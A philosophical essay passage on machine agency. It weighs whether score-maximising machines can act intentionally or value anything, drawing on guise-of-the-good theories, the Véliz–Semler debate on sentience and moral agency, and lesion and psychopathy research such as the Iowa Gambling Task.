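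Now suppose that the disposition is isolated, but he has a strong sense that radios ought to be on. A true story that Boswell retells suggests that this hardly helps. A man named Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when it struck him that he should kneel in front of an approaching car. He knelt, and the car stopped just in time. Kneeling had seemed to make perfect sense, but he couldn't tell the driver why he had done it, and he still couldn't explain it some 25 years later. Boswell concludes that an action makes sense to someone only if she sees some specific kind of good in it, such as honour or freedom, and that a bare sense that she ought to do it is not enough.

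Finally, suppose that silence frightens the radio man and that voices calm him. His behaviour is now easy to understand, but the change both gives him a good to pursue and connects the radios to other things he wants. A man who finds voices calming will turn on a television too, and won't bother with a radio whose speaker is broken. Quinn's example therefore can't show that a missing value is the whole problem. The isolation of the man's urge from his other wants probably explains much of what is odd about him, but not all of it, since he is still puzzling when he carries batteries and skips lunch.

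The robot's disposition toward radios isn't isolated from its other goals, because it has none. If isolation were the man's only problem, the robot wouldn't share it. If his problem is that he sees nothing good in what he does, the robot seems to have the same problem. Its score doesn't solve this, because a score, like Dave's sense that he should kneel, can settle what to do without indicating what is good about doing it.

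### Is a machine deaf to good reasons intelligent?

*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, by Wright and Sparks (2023), goes further and denies that such a machine is intelligent. They criticise what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the *standard model* of AI, in which machines pursue fixed objectives that people give them. Russell himself objects to this model because people rarely specify their objectives precisely enough to avoid harmful surprises, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. He proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and try to find out. These machines would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch them off.

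Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement, but they point out that what people want can be pointless or bad. However well a machine satisfies human preferences, they think it isn't really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do.

That can't be right as it stands, because it would also rule out clever villains. Jill had no good reason to kill her uncle, but she may have planned the murder brilliantly. A more plausible claim is that a machine lacks one important part of intelligence if it can't consider whether its goals are worth pursuing. Jill can consider whether a fortune is worth a murder, even if she gets the answer wrong, while the radio robot can't consider whether there is any point in having 300 radios on at once.

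The robot's inability to evaluate its goals is a serious limitation, but it doesn't show that the robot can't act intentionally. A two-year-old who pushes a chair to the counter to get the biscuits can't evaluate her goals either, but she pushes it on purpose. The guise of the good requires only that she see something good about the biscuits, not that she ask whether they are worth having.

### Which versions exclude a machine that maximises a score?

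For a machine that maximises a score, it makes little difference whether the thesis is strong or weak. The machine always picks the option that it ranks highest. If ranking an option first amounts to judging it best, the machine meets the strong version more reliably than people, who often seem to violate it, for example by pouring a fourth glass of wine against their better judgement. If ranking is not a way of seeing good at all, the machine fails even the weak version.

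Ranking options may not be a way of seeing good in them. Suppose a program picks the option with the highest score. An engineer could rewrite it to give each option a penalty and pick the lowest. The new program would make exactly the same choices, so it would be arbitrary to say that the original looked for the best option and the new one avoided the worst.

The other differences between the versions matter more. The table applies each version to a machine that has no concepts and chooses by score. None of these philosophers had such a machine in mind, so the verdicts are inferences from what each version requires.

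| Version | What it requires | Could the machine act intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Desiring something, which makes it "good" | Yes, if pursuing a goal counts as desiring |
| Tenenbaum | An attitude that aims at the good, with no need for the concept | Unclear |
| Boyle and Lavin | A nature that sets a standard of what is good for the agent | Probably not |
| Boswell | Awareness of a specific kind of good | No, unless its numbers represent such a good to it |
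| Raz | A belief that the action has some value, in creatures with concepts | The thesis doesn't settle it |

Tenenbaum's version is the hardest to apply. According to Orsi, Tenenbaum suggests that a creature can conceive of something as good, whatever concepts it has, if it moves in the right way from partial considerations to an overall verdict. The imaginary weapon that counts deaths seems to do something like this when it weighs a likely hit against the expected deaths.

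Tenenbaum could reply that nothing in the weapon aims at getting the value of these things right, since it would never correct the weight its engineers gave to each death. This reply is less convincing for a machine that learns its values from rewards, because such a machine does revise its values. But it revises them only to match the rewards. If the engineers rewarded it for finding spoiled food, it would learn to value spoiled food and wouldn't treat that as a mistake.

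Boyle and Lavin identify goal-directed activity by asking whether a larger activity explains a smaller one. A cat crouches because it is stalking a bird, and it crouches in order to catch the bird. A tumble dryer shakes because it is running its spin cycle, but it doesn't shake in order to complete the cycle. A Harpy drone looks more like the cat by this test, since it circles in order to find a radar. However, Boyle and Lavin think that such explanations properly apply only to something whose own nature sets a standard of what is good for it. As with the enactivists' norms, it is hard to see how a drone could have such a standard if engineers decide what counts as doing well for it.

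Raz's version requires a belief about value, but he sets aside animals that have no concepts, so it would be unfair to use it to exclude a machine that has none. It would apply to a machine that did have concepts. If that machine acted without seeing any value in what it did, Raz might compare it to a kleptomaniac who steals a tin of gherkins that she doesn't want. He thinks she acts intentionally only in some respects, because her condition imposes the goal on her from outside. But her condition interferes with her normal ability to act for her own goals, and a machine whose goals all came from engineers might lack that ability.

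Rejecting the guise of the good doesn't automatically make the machine an agent either. Orsi describes a rival theory on which an action is intentional if a belief and a desire cause it in the right way, whether or not the agent sees anything good in it. A planner would probably count as an agent on this theory, since its model of the maze could serve as the belief and the value it assigns to food as the desire. But Setiya thinks that someone who acts for a reason must also have a belief about why she is acting, and the planner has no beliefs about itself. In later work, Velleman argued that action aims at conscious control of one's own behaviour, which most machines couldn't achieve.

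The guise of the good is therefore difficult to use against machines. If it requires beliefs about value, it is plausible only with an exception for dogs and babies, and the same exception could then apply to a simple machine. A version that includes dogs and babies has to set a low standard for seeing something as good, perhaps low enough for a machine to meet. A defender who wants to count the dog running to the door as an agent, but not the machine, has to find a relevant feature that only the dog has. This might be a living nature of its own, as Boyle and Lavin's account suggests, or the ability to feel pleased that its owner is home.

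## Can something that feels nothing value anything?

A dog that is pleased when its owner comes home feels something, and a thermostat presumably doesn't. Véliz thinks this difference helps decide which things can be moral agents. What matters on her view is *sentience*, the ability to feel at least pleasure and pain. That is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a creature might see colours and shapes without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. Her argument has roughly these steps:

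1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, you must have felt pain yourself.
2. For a system that feels nothing, values are at most weighted items on a list.
3. So a system that feels nothing cannot value anything.
4. Whatever values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, and so cannot be a moral agent.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she can't prove the fifth step, that algorithms feel nothing. But she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says that algorithms feel. The first step doesn't require people to have had the same experience as those they sympathise with. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because other pains have given him some idea of what she is going through.

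The argument shifts from understanding value in its first step to valuing in its third. A torturer who has had a broken rib himself may know exactly what he is doing to his victim and not care. Véliz can accept this, because she holds that feeling is necessary for moral agency, but not that it is sufficient. She allows that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may be necessary too.

Her conclusion concerns moral agency, so a chess program could still be an agent of a simpler kind. But she denies that the shopping robot has reasons partly because it has no desires. If lacking desires is enough to rule out having reasons, the chess program has no reason for moving its bishop either.

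### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It complains about the weather and cries at sad films, but feels nothing. If zombies are possible, consciousness must be something more than the physical body. Véliz asks a similar question about morality by imagining *moral zombies*, which act just as human moral agents do. They give to charity, betray their friends and apologise, but they never feel sympathy or guilt.

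Véliz finds the idea of a moral zombie being a moral agent incoherent, though she agrees that we can imagine one doing good and harm, since even a hurricane can do harm. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave.

This example will mostly persuade people who already think that understanding pain requires having felt it. The zombie moved because she said it hurt, and like a person, it would have stayed put if she had asked it to. It will also be more careful around her feet in future. Someone who thinks this is all it takes to respond to a reason will say that the zombie did.

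Véliz also calls sentience the foundation of an "internal moral lab". On her account, when we think about doing something, we imagine the consequences, and we flinch at the thought of injuring someone or smile at the thought of pleasing a friend. We learn through feeling what other people stand to gain or lose, and feeling also moves us to act. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally.

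Véliz denies that algorithms fall short only because they aren't intelligent enough yet. She argues that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest, and that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a cleverer program needn't care about anyone. This is a good reason to think that algorithms lack something other than intelligence, but it doesn't show that the missing thing is feeling.

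### Giving a damn

John Haugeland made a related complaint in 1979: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Rousse, 2025).

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on Haugeland's essay, repeats his translation example, in which a dog frightened a woman's pet rat and it ran up inside her trouser leg. Any movement might have crushed the rat, so she "very sheepishly" let down her jeans in public to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator can pick the right one only by seeing that she was embarrassed. He thought embarrassment could be understood only by a being with a sense of itself that matters to it and that events can compromise.

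Language models now translate such stories well, so the complaint has not held up as a prediction about translation. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies the complaint to language models as a claim about what understanding is. On this reading, understanding requires caring and taking responsibility, so a good translation wouldn't prove that the translator understood the story.

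In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland argued that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He thought it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that someone who refuses on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule.

Another of Haugeland's remarks in the interview weakens this contrast. The philosopher John Searle had imagined following English instructions for producing Chinese sentences, and argued that a computer following the same rules would understand no more Chinese than he did. Haugeland replied that nobody expected the processor to understand Chinese, only the whole system that contains it. Similarly, a processor that can't refuse its program could be part of a system that can refuse a request. A chatbot can decline to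 write a threatening letter while its processor follows every instruction in its program. Haugeland could still deny that the chatbot takes responsibility for declining, especially if it declines only because a company trained it to.

Harry Frankfurt's work helps to separate caring about something from having feelings. A review of his book *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how he distinguished caring about something from merely desiring it. In an earlier essay, Frankfurt wrote that a person who cares about something is invested in it, so that she gains when it flourishes and loses when it suffers. A man who wants an ice cream won't mind if the craving passes, but if he cares about his garden, he will worry when he finds he is losing interest in it. Frankfurt thought caring was mainly a matter of the will, of what people are committed to and want to go on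 wanting.

Véliz supports her view by quoting Frankfurt, who held that free agents guide their conduct by what they really care about. That helps her only if caring requires feeling. A machine could have a lasting goal and protect it from passing impulses without feeling anything. But Frankfurt's account of caring also includes being vulnerable to loss. That is harder for a machine to satisfy, since it isn't obvious that anything can be a loss for something that feels nothing.

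Rousse suggests that values are abstractions from caring that people mistake for caring itself. A company that adopts customer satisfaction as a value may pursue it until its employees' work becomes dangerous and humiliating. Rousse asks whether an AI agent's pre-programmed goal is another such abstraction. If it is, Véliz's list of weighted items is an abstraction from people's caring, written down by engineers.

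### Giving a machine something to lose

Living things keep their bodies within the limits that life requires, a process called *homeostasis*. Man and Damasio (2019) think that in creatures with minds, feelings express how well this is going. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they propose robots that would regulate themselves in a similar way and have their own survival as a goal. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that could sense danger to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour.

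"Would have to" seems too strong, because bacteria keep themselves alive without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. Man and Damasio say only that such machines might, under certain conditions, acquire something akin to feelings. A machine could also protect itself only because being destroyed would stop it from finishing its task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", and Véliz objects that the word suggests feelings such as hunger or fear. Man and Damasio's robot would value its survival for its own sake, in the sense that survival is not a means to some other task, but that doesn't settle whether it would feel anything when in danger.

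Suppose an artificial system could feel, and engineers put it into a weapon. A drone that dreaded being shot down would have something at stake, but it could still be completely indifferent to the people it attacked.

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) have the more modest aim of giving a program what they call "cold" concerns, and they leave felt concerns to future research. When a parent notices that her children are in the room, she has a certain sensation and also the bare information that they are there. Botelho and colleagues call the information the "cold" part of her awareness. Their program starts with no notion of its own goals. It observes its actions, such as moving one object on to another, works out what goal would make sense of them, and records how each action contributed to that goal. They say it then has cold concerns.

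Yet a program of this kind may represent itself as having goals that don't affect what it does. Suppose a woman discovers from her bank statements that she has been giving money to a donkey sanctuary for years. If she never thinks about it again, she has learned something about her behaviour, but she doesn't care about donkeys.

### Building a moral agent without feelings

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that they could succeed, because the capacities that moral agency requires don't depend on consciousness.

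In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and so couldn't act intentionally. Semler and Véliz therefore agree that those systems weren't moral agents, but they disagree about what the systems lacked.

The first capacity is action, which on the standard theory comes from beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs don't seem to need feelings. Someone going to Zurich packs her passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and believing that usually doesn't feel like anything. Intentions don't seem to need feelings either, especially if having an intention means having a plan.

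It is harder to say whether something that feels nothing can have desires, because many philosophers define a desire by what it does. On this view, a desire for coffee is a state that, together with the belief that there is coffee in the kitchen, makes you go to the kitchen. Semler takes this definition, which doesn't mention feelings, from Philip Pettit. The value that the maze planner assigns to food would come close to meeting it.

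On a rival view, wanting something involves enjoying it or looking forward to enjoying it. Semler repeats Timothy Schroeder's objection that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. But a defender of this view could reply that the desire is the disposition to feel pleasure, which exists before the pleasure does. In that case, a being that could never feel pleasure would have no desires.

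Semler describes a woman who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard but feels no longing for it. Véliz could reply that the woman wants the marker only as a means to something else, and that this chain of wants must end in something she feels. Semler doubts this, because even the woman's wish to share her knowledge may have no feeling attached.

That is plausible for any particular desire at any particular moment, but it doesn't follow that a being could have desires without ever feeling anything. Similarly, any one cheque can bounce, but cheques would not exist if all of them had always bounced.

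Having a desire isn't the same as valuing its object. A smoker may light a cigarette while wishing she didn't want it. A theory that defines valuing by what it does would therefore need to require something like the commitment Frankfurt describes, in addition to desire. A machine might have that commitment too, if commitment can also be defined by what it does.

### Do companies value anything?

Companies and states seem to be agents with no feelings of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents, and that a group's attitudes needn't match those of most of its members.

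| | Is it dangerous? | Is it beyond repair? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each reason separately, it concludes that the factory is dangerous and beyond repair, so it closes the factory, even though two of the three directors think it should stay open. The board has made this decision for reasons, although it has no feelings about it.

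A company's directors do feel things, however. Semler acknowledges this and doesn't rest the argument on groups. A board may care about its workers because its members can imagine being injured. The way we punish companies fits this explanation. Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would be meaningless as a punishment, because the robot doesn't value freedom. Fining a company is meaningful, but perhaps only because its shareholders and managers mind losing money.

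If programs replaced the directors one at a time, each voting exactly as the director before it would have voted, the board's decisions would stay the same. On Semler's view, the board might still value its workers' safety after the last director had left, but on Véliz's view it can't. Groups are good evidence that an agent as a whole needn't have feelings, but they can't show that something could be an agent if no part of it had feelings.

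### Moral concepts and moral reasons

A toddler can act but has no moral concepts, so moral agency takes more than action. Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it accurately, and that moral concepts probably require at least the ability to tell a moral rule from a convention. Semler sees no role for feelings in abstract concepts such as equality. Even a concept connected with a sensation may not require having felt it, since people can know what sandpaper is without ever touching any.

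Pain is a harder case. Semler distinguishes the first-person concept of pain, which people apply to themselves, from the third-person concept they apply to others. The robot would lack the first-person concept. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

Véliz could ask how the robot knows that pain is bad. It can observe that people avoid pain and call it bad, but to conclude that pain *is* bad, it seems to have to trust creatures who have felt it. This may not be a serious defect, since people also take much of what they know on trust. But if only such robots existed, there would be no one who had felt pain for them to trust.

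Semler also considers a comparison between the concepts *morally wrong* and *red*. In the example, a blind woman has a device that identifies the colour of anything she touches. Raffaele Rodogno argues that she still couldn't grasp some things about colours, such as why a certain colour is calming. Similarly, he argues, someone without moral emotions couldn't grasp part of what "wrong" means. Semler answers that the blind woman could learn which colours calm people, and even how they affect the brain. It would also be odd to say that she had no concept of red at all.

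A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. According to Semler, this involves noticing the morally relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and being ready to decide differently if the facts were different. Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be willing to take the longer one.

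Véliz argues that an agent must "*feel* the pull of reason". Semler replies that feelings can mislead people, and that we can follow an argument without feeling its force. Semler thinks that if we learned someone had made a series of sensitive moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't call her unresponsive to reasons.

Véliz also argues that a machine can follow only instructions, which are imperfect substitutes for reasons. A program instructed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but sooner or later the program would face another case that its instructions handled badly. The imaginary weapon that destroys a hospital's generator fails in a similar way. But this is a problem with fixed rules, as Semler says of a similar argument. A robot that could feel pain would also refuse to vaccinate children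 if it had to obey the same instructions.

It is less clear what would move an unfeeling robot to act morally. Semler points out that most philosophers deny that people do everything for their own pleasure, and suggests that the robot could want other people to be well off. It might even be less selfish than people, since it wouldn't enjoy getting what it wanted for itself. Véliz could agree about people's motives. A mother who runs into the road after her child is frightened for him, even though she isn't trying to make herself feel better. The question is whether anything in the robot could count as concern without fear or any other feeling, which is part of the earlier disagreement about desire.

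### Is one experience of pain enough?

Semler uses Alison Hills's test of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why and give one in her own words. She can also conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, give the reasons when told that it is wrong, and do both for similar acts. For example, someone who understands why it is wrong to read a friend's diary can see what is wrong with reading his messages. None of these abilities seems to require feeling anything.

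Semler adds that people regularly understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had. People who have never been refugees can see that it matters when someone else is one. A woman who has sometimes been sad shouldn't tell a depressed friend that she knows what he is going through, so her understanding of depression can't come from ordinary sadness. Many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

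However, everyone in these examples has felt something, and Véliz asks only for some experience of pleasure and pain. The octopus example may even support her view, because people who worry about octopuses probably assume that pain is bad for an octopus in something like the way their own pain is bad for them. The woman can't tell from her own sadness what depression is like, but she may have learned from it that a state of mind can be bad to be in.

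Semler challenges defenders of this view to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt pain could help someone understand morality more broadly. The second is harder to explain, because feeling pain doesn't teach anyone why it is wrong to break a promise to a friend who has since died. So a being that had never felt anything might be unable to fully understand suffering but might still understand much of the rest of morality. Semler admits that this possibility is partly speculative, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

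### What would count as evidence?

Véliz claims that something that cannot feel cannot value anything, and Semler disagrees. Both accept that feelings help people notice what matters and move them to act on it. Semler thinks any other mechanism that did the same jobs would be enough. Véliz thinks that being able to feel something about a thing is part of what it means for that thing to matter to you. Her view is more plausible for valuing than for understanding, because we can test understanding by seeing how someone handles a new case, but it is hard to say what it would mean for something to matter to a being with no point of view.

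*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that observation alone can't settle whether a complete moral agent needs consciousness. That must be right about philosophical zombies, which by definition behave exactly like us but aren't conscious. But other kinds of evidence could still make one answer more plausible.

If a theory of consciousness showed that anything organised in the right way feels, whatever it is made of, then zombies would be impossible. A machine that resembled us closely enough to be a moral agent might then have feelings too. Even if Véliz is right that moral agents must feel, that requirement would then exclude far fewer machines than she expects.

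*Artificial Persons* (2026) cites an argument by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together predict that some AI systems could have well-being without phenomenal consciousness. If so, an unfeeling machine could have something to lose, which would remove one obstacle to its caring in Frankfurt's sense. However, philosophers developed most of these theories with humans and animals in mind. Véliz makes a similar point about theories of responsibility. She thinks sentience gets little attention in them because, until recently, everyone who made decisions about other people's lives was obviously sentient.

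Evidence about machines is hard to interpret while nobody knows which machines are conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests asking whether an AI system has states that would be pleasant or unpleasant experiences if it were conscious. The proposal is about how people should treat AI systems, but it also helps here. A machine with no such states would be a poor candidate for valuing anything, even if valuing doesn't require consciousness.

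The imaginary weapon that counts deaths probably has no states that mark where bad ends and good begins, since adding the same number to all its scores makes no difference to what it does. If a more sophisticated machine had such states and they affected everything it did, Semler would have a much stronger example, though Véliz could still ask whether the machine felt them.

Another test is to study people who have lost most of their feelings through illness or injury. If such a person still valued her friends and her work, feeling would seem less essential to valuing. If she could still reason well but nothing mattered to her any more, Véliz's claim would look stronger. Neither result would be conclusive, because she would once have had feelings, and her values might depend on what she learned from them.

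## What do people show whose knowledge of value has come apart from their choices?

Damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region near the midline of the brain just above the eye sockets, can blunt a person's emotions but leave their intelligence intact. The best-known patient, whom researchers call EVR, was prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgery for a brain tumour left him with damage to this region on both sides.

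Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then became too unreliable and disorganised to stay in work, and a business he started went bankrupt. His marriage ended, he quickly took up with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. The researchers who first described him called his condition "acquired sociopathy".

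### Could EVR still tell what mattered?

Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to treat other people. His solutions to the social problems and ethical dilemmas they described were about as good as those of healthy people. He could also think of possible actions and imagine what might result from each.

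But answering questions about an imaginary quarrel is easier than noticing a real one. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with damage to this region were worse than healthy volunteers at reading emotions that people express without words. Schneider and Koenigs suggest this is partly because such patients look less at other people's eyes, and they read faces better when someone tells them to look there. Patients also think of fewer workable solutions to everyday problems, such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill. EVR's knowledge may therefore have survived better than that of most patients.

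### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues invented a card game to study EVR's problem in the laboratory (*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, 1994). The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty.

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
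|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in ten cards | 5, totalling $1,250 | 1, of $1,250 | 5, totalling $250 | 1, of $250 |
| Result after ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

At these rates, someone who took every card from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the original loan. Players don't know when the penalties will come or when the game will end. Even people with excellent memories who tried to keep track couldn't calculate each deck's value, so players have to rely on rough impressions.

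The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then mostly switched to C and D. EVR and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group. The published statistics imply that the patients and the healthy players differed by more than three standard deviations on average. But Bechara and colleagues chose the six patients partly because they made bad decisions in daily life, so we can't infer from this difference how often this kind of damage causes the problem.

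To test whether the patients were greedy for large wins or simply did not mind losing, Bechara and colleagues tried a version in which punishment came immediately and reward came later. The patients seemed to be influenced more by the immediate punishment than by the delayed reward. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

In a later experiment, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the same group interrupted the game to ask players what they had worked out, and measured tiny changes in their sweating. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more before they took a card from a risky deck, but the patients never did. Some of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

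Damasio explains this with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When people have learned that a choice tends to turn out badly, considering it triggers an emotional signal in the body, or the brain's representation of one, that helps steer them away. They may not be aware of the signal. Damasio thinks the patients lack it, so they can know that a deck is bad without being put off it.

### Do healthy players need a hidden signal?

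The 1997 experiment also seemed to show that healthy players make good choices before they know which decks are good. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said. The original researchers had asked only broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game."

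Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck and estimated its wins and losses after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. From the start, most of this group could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. In a later exchange, Maia and McClelland (2005) added that by card 50, at least 80% knew that C and D were the good decks.

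These results show that we don't need unconscious signals to explain how healthy people play. But they don't explain why some patients who knew which decks were bad kept choosing them. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their hypothesis was meant to explain this kind of gap between knowledge and action.

Maia and McClelland have a simpler explanation for the patients' choices. Decks A and B look best at the start, and deck B's $1,250 penalty doesn't appear until about the ninth card. To do well, players have to give up the preference they formed from the early cards. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that A and B no longer had this early advantage, the patients did about as well as healthy people. If the patients lacked the signals that steer people away from bad choices, they should have struggled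 with the reordered decks too.

Bechara and colleagues answer that giving up an old response may depend on an emotional signal to stop. They also point out that the patients leave a bad deck after a heavy loss, but return to it sooner than healthy players. This reply could save a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the signals help people change their choices, but it doesn't support the idea that nothing EVR knows about value can motivate him.

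Schneider and Koenigs describe a devaluation experiment in which patients kept choosing foods they had just eaten their fill of, much as some rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. In another experiment, patients had trouble learning which of two decks was better but could still learn which of two hand movements was better. These patients resemble the maze program that stores a value for turning left but none for the food it will find there. If acting for a reason requires goal-directed control, a patient who reaches for food he is tired of may not be acting for a reason. But it would be very strange to say he has stopped being an agent.

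### Can someone judge that she ought to act and feel no pull at all?

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies uses these patients to attack motivational internalism. In its moral form, this view holds that anyone who judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. According to Roskies, the patients judge correctly what they ought to do, but their judgements don't motivate them at all. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) defends internalism against this argument.

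The gambling results are consistent with patients having some motivation to do what they judge best. A patient who avoids deck B for several turns after losing $1,250 clearly has some motivation to avoid losses, though it doesn't last. He may be like a man who sincerely resolves every night to get up early and every morning goes back to sleep. The game also can't show whether moral judgements motivate him, because losing play money isn't a moral failing.

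### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy involves shallow emotions, a callous lack of empathy, impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Psychopaths seem to be better examples than EVR of people who know what is right and don't care, but it is harder to show that they know what is right.

*Psychopaths and blame* explains a test that psychologists first used with children. Children as young as three agree that talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but say that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong. The rule against talking is conventional, because it depends on an authority, and the rule against pulling hair is moral.

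In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals. The psychopaths largely failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule. They tended to say that every act on the list would be wrong whatever the authorities said, rather than treating violence as a mere breach of etiquette. Blair argued that psychopaths don't empathise with victims, so they don't see suffering as counting against an act independently of the rules. But patients who hope for release also have a motive to sound strict about everything.

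In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the acts were moral violations, so the prisoners could no longer do well by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores didn't predict how accurately they sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did, and so did intelligence. This larger study gives good reason to doubt that psychopaths in general can't tell moral rules from conventions.

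Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser had drawn a bolder conclusion in 2010, that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. They asked 14 psychopathic offenders about dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Like healthy people and other offenders, the psychopaths thought it was worse to cause the harm through physical contact. With so few psychopaths, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. They also tested only what psychopaths judge to be right, so the claim that psychopaths don't care rests on their behaviour outside the laboratory.

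Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, come closer to testing both halves of the claim. They asked people whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits were related to what people said they would do but not to what they judged acceptable. Both measures were answers to hypothetical dilemmas, so the study did not observe what people actually do.

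More recent work suggests that the judgements of people with psychopathic traits may differ too. In a typical dilemma, breaking a moral rule produces the best result, so someone who approves of breaking it may care a lot about results or very little about rules. Newer experiments vary the rule and the result separately. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of such experiments, finds that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms. Some studies also find them less sensitive to consequences, but others don't. Weaker knowledge of society's norms and different personal standards both seem to contribute. Many participants were students or people doing paid surveys online, so the results may not apply to psychopathic criminals.

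*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles and can miss a person's trouble judging emotional harm. Someone can learn from the law that killing is wrong, but he may need to understand fear to see why it is wrong to frighten a stranger for fun.

The definition of psychopathy may explain some of the disagreement. The standard clinical checklist covers manipulativeness, emotional shallowness, an impulsive lifestyle and a record of antisocial behaviour. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that these components were related to moral decisions in opposing ways, so two people with the same total score could judge a dilemma differently. The slogan that psychopaths know but don't care is therefore too simple, since many of them know which acts count as wrong but may understand less well why some of those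 acts are wrong.

### What do these people still care about?

EVR started a business, and a swindler may plan a fraud for months. Both are clearly agents, so an agent doesn't need normal moral feelings. It is less clear whether a severe psychopath is a full moral agent, because philosophers disagree about how much psychopaths understand and whether it is fair to blame them.

But neither EVR nor the swindler is indifferent to everything. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with ventromedial damage often show too much anger and frustration, but less guilt and embarrassment. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. The patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people do. Someone who gives up $2 because he resents another player keeping $8 cares about something.

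People with strong psychopathic traits also want things. In the research on fear and physical harm, participants with high scores were more likely to report threatening people or using force to get money or goods. They cared about the money, even if they didn't care about their victims. So these cases can't show that an agent could value nothing at all, and they are compatible with the philosophical claim that valuing depends on feeling.

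### Why is it hard to draw conclusions about machines?

Even if EVR and psychopaths are agents without normal moral feelings, it doesn't follow that a machine with no feelings at all can be an agent. EVR lost part of his emotional life but kept his other desires, his beliefs and a body that could be hungry or hurt. A drone may never have had any of these. The same difference weakens comparisons between an autonomous weapon and a sociopathic soldier.

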